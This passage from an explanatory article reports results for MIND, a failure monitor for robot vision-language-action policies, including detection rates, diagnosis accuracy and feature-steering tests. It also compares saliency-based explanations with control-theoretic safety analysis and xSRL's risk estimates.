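The monitor was about as accurate with the readable, named features as with the full output. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND caught 99 per cent of the failures, while the other monitor caught 95 per cent. MIND's typical alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. This is early detection rather than prediction, though it may leave time to stop the robot.

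The results for LingBot-VLA are weak because the monitors received only the opening frames of each attempt, and 58 of the 91 failures in lifting the pot happened after both arms had grasped it. On the real arm, with 19 attempts at the pot and lid task and 22 at the cups task, the results in the table are statistically compatible with guessing. The best of several variants that the team had fixed in advance caught 8 of 11 failures with the pot and lid, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and gave one false alarm in 8 successes. For the cups, the best variant caught 8 of 14 failures, also with one false alarm in 8 successes.

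MIND was much worse at naming the type of failure. A language model turned the monitor's record into a short diagnosis, which agreed with the simulator on only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to their list of facts, which does not cover the stages of a task in enough detail.

A feature's name can also give the wrong idea of its effect. The team tested this by holding a feature at a high value while the simulated robot ran. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features, raising the share of steps in that direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92. In π0.5, holding the feature named for forward movement along one axis reduced the share of such forward steps from 36 to 6 per cent. The feature reliably accompanied forward movement, but the gradient of the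 action with respect to the feature pointed the other way. As with the pendulum's gains, the correlation did not reveal the gradient's sign.

MIND's statistical model learns from the outcomes of real or simulated attempts. Those outcomes depend on the plant, so MIND avoids one limit of relevance scores. But it learns only from labelled failures. The pendulum that settles at the signal of a spare channel succeeds in every training episode, so a monitor fitted to those episodes would have no example of the fault.

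### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have applied relevance scores and control analysis to the same controllers and then compared both with the failures that followed. The nearest work compares other things. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, argue that saliency maps are inadequate where safety matters, because each map explains one decision while risk builds up over many. Their alternative trains two functions for a finished policy. One estimates future reward, and the other estimates the future cost of safety violations:

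Q_risk(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ·c(s_t, a_t) ],

where c is the cost of a violation at each step, and γ discounts later violations. A graph then shows both values for groups of similar states.

Q_risk depends on what happens after the action, so it resembles a backward reachable tube, but it is learned from data and not proved correct. In user studies, people understood a policy's risks better from graphs of its whole behaviour than from explanations of single decisions. Shefin and colleagues did not test relevance scores against stability margins or reachable sets.

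A direct test would be practical with small policies. Researchers could train a few dozen controllers, record each method's predictions, then change the machine and count the failures. The result would depend largely on which changes they chose, because a heavier load does not alter the gradients at any observation and disconnecting a spare channel does not alter the eigenvalues. An overall winner would therefore mean little unless they also reported results for each kind of change.
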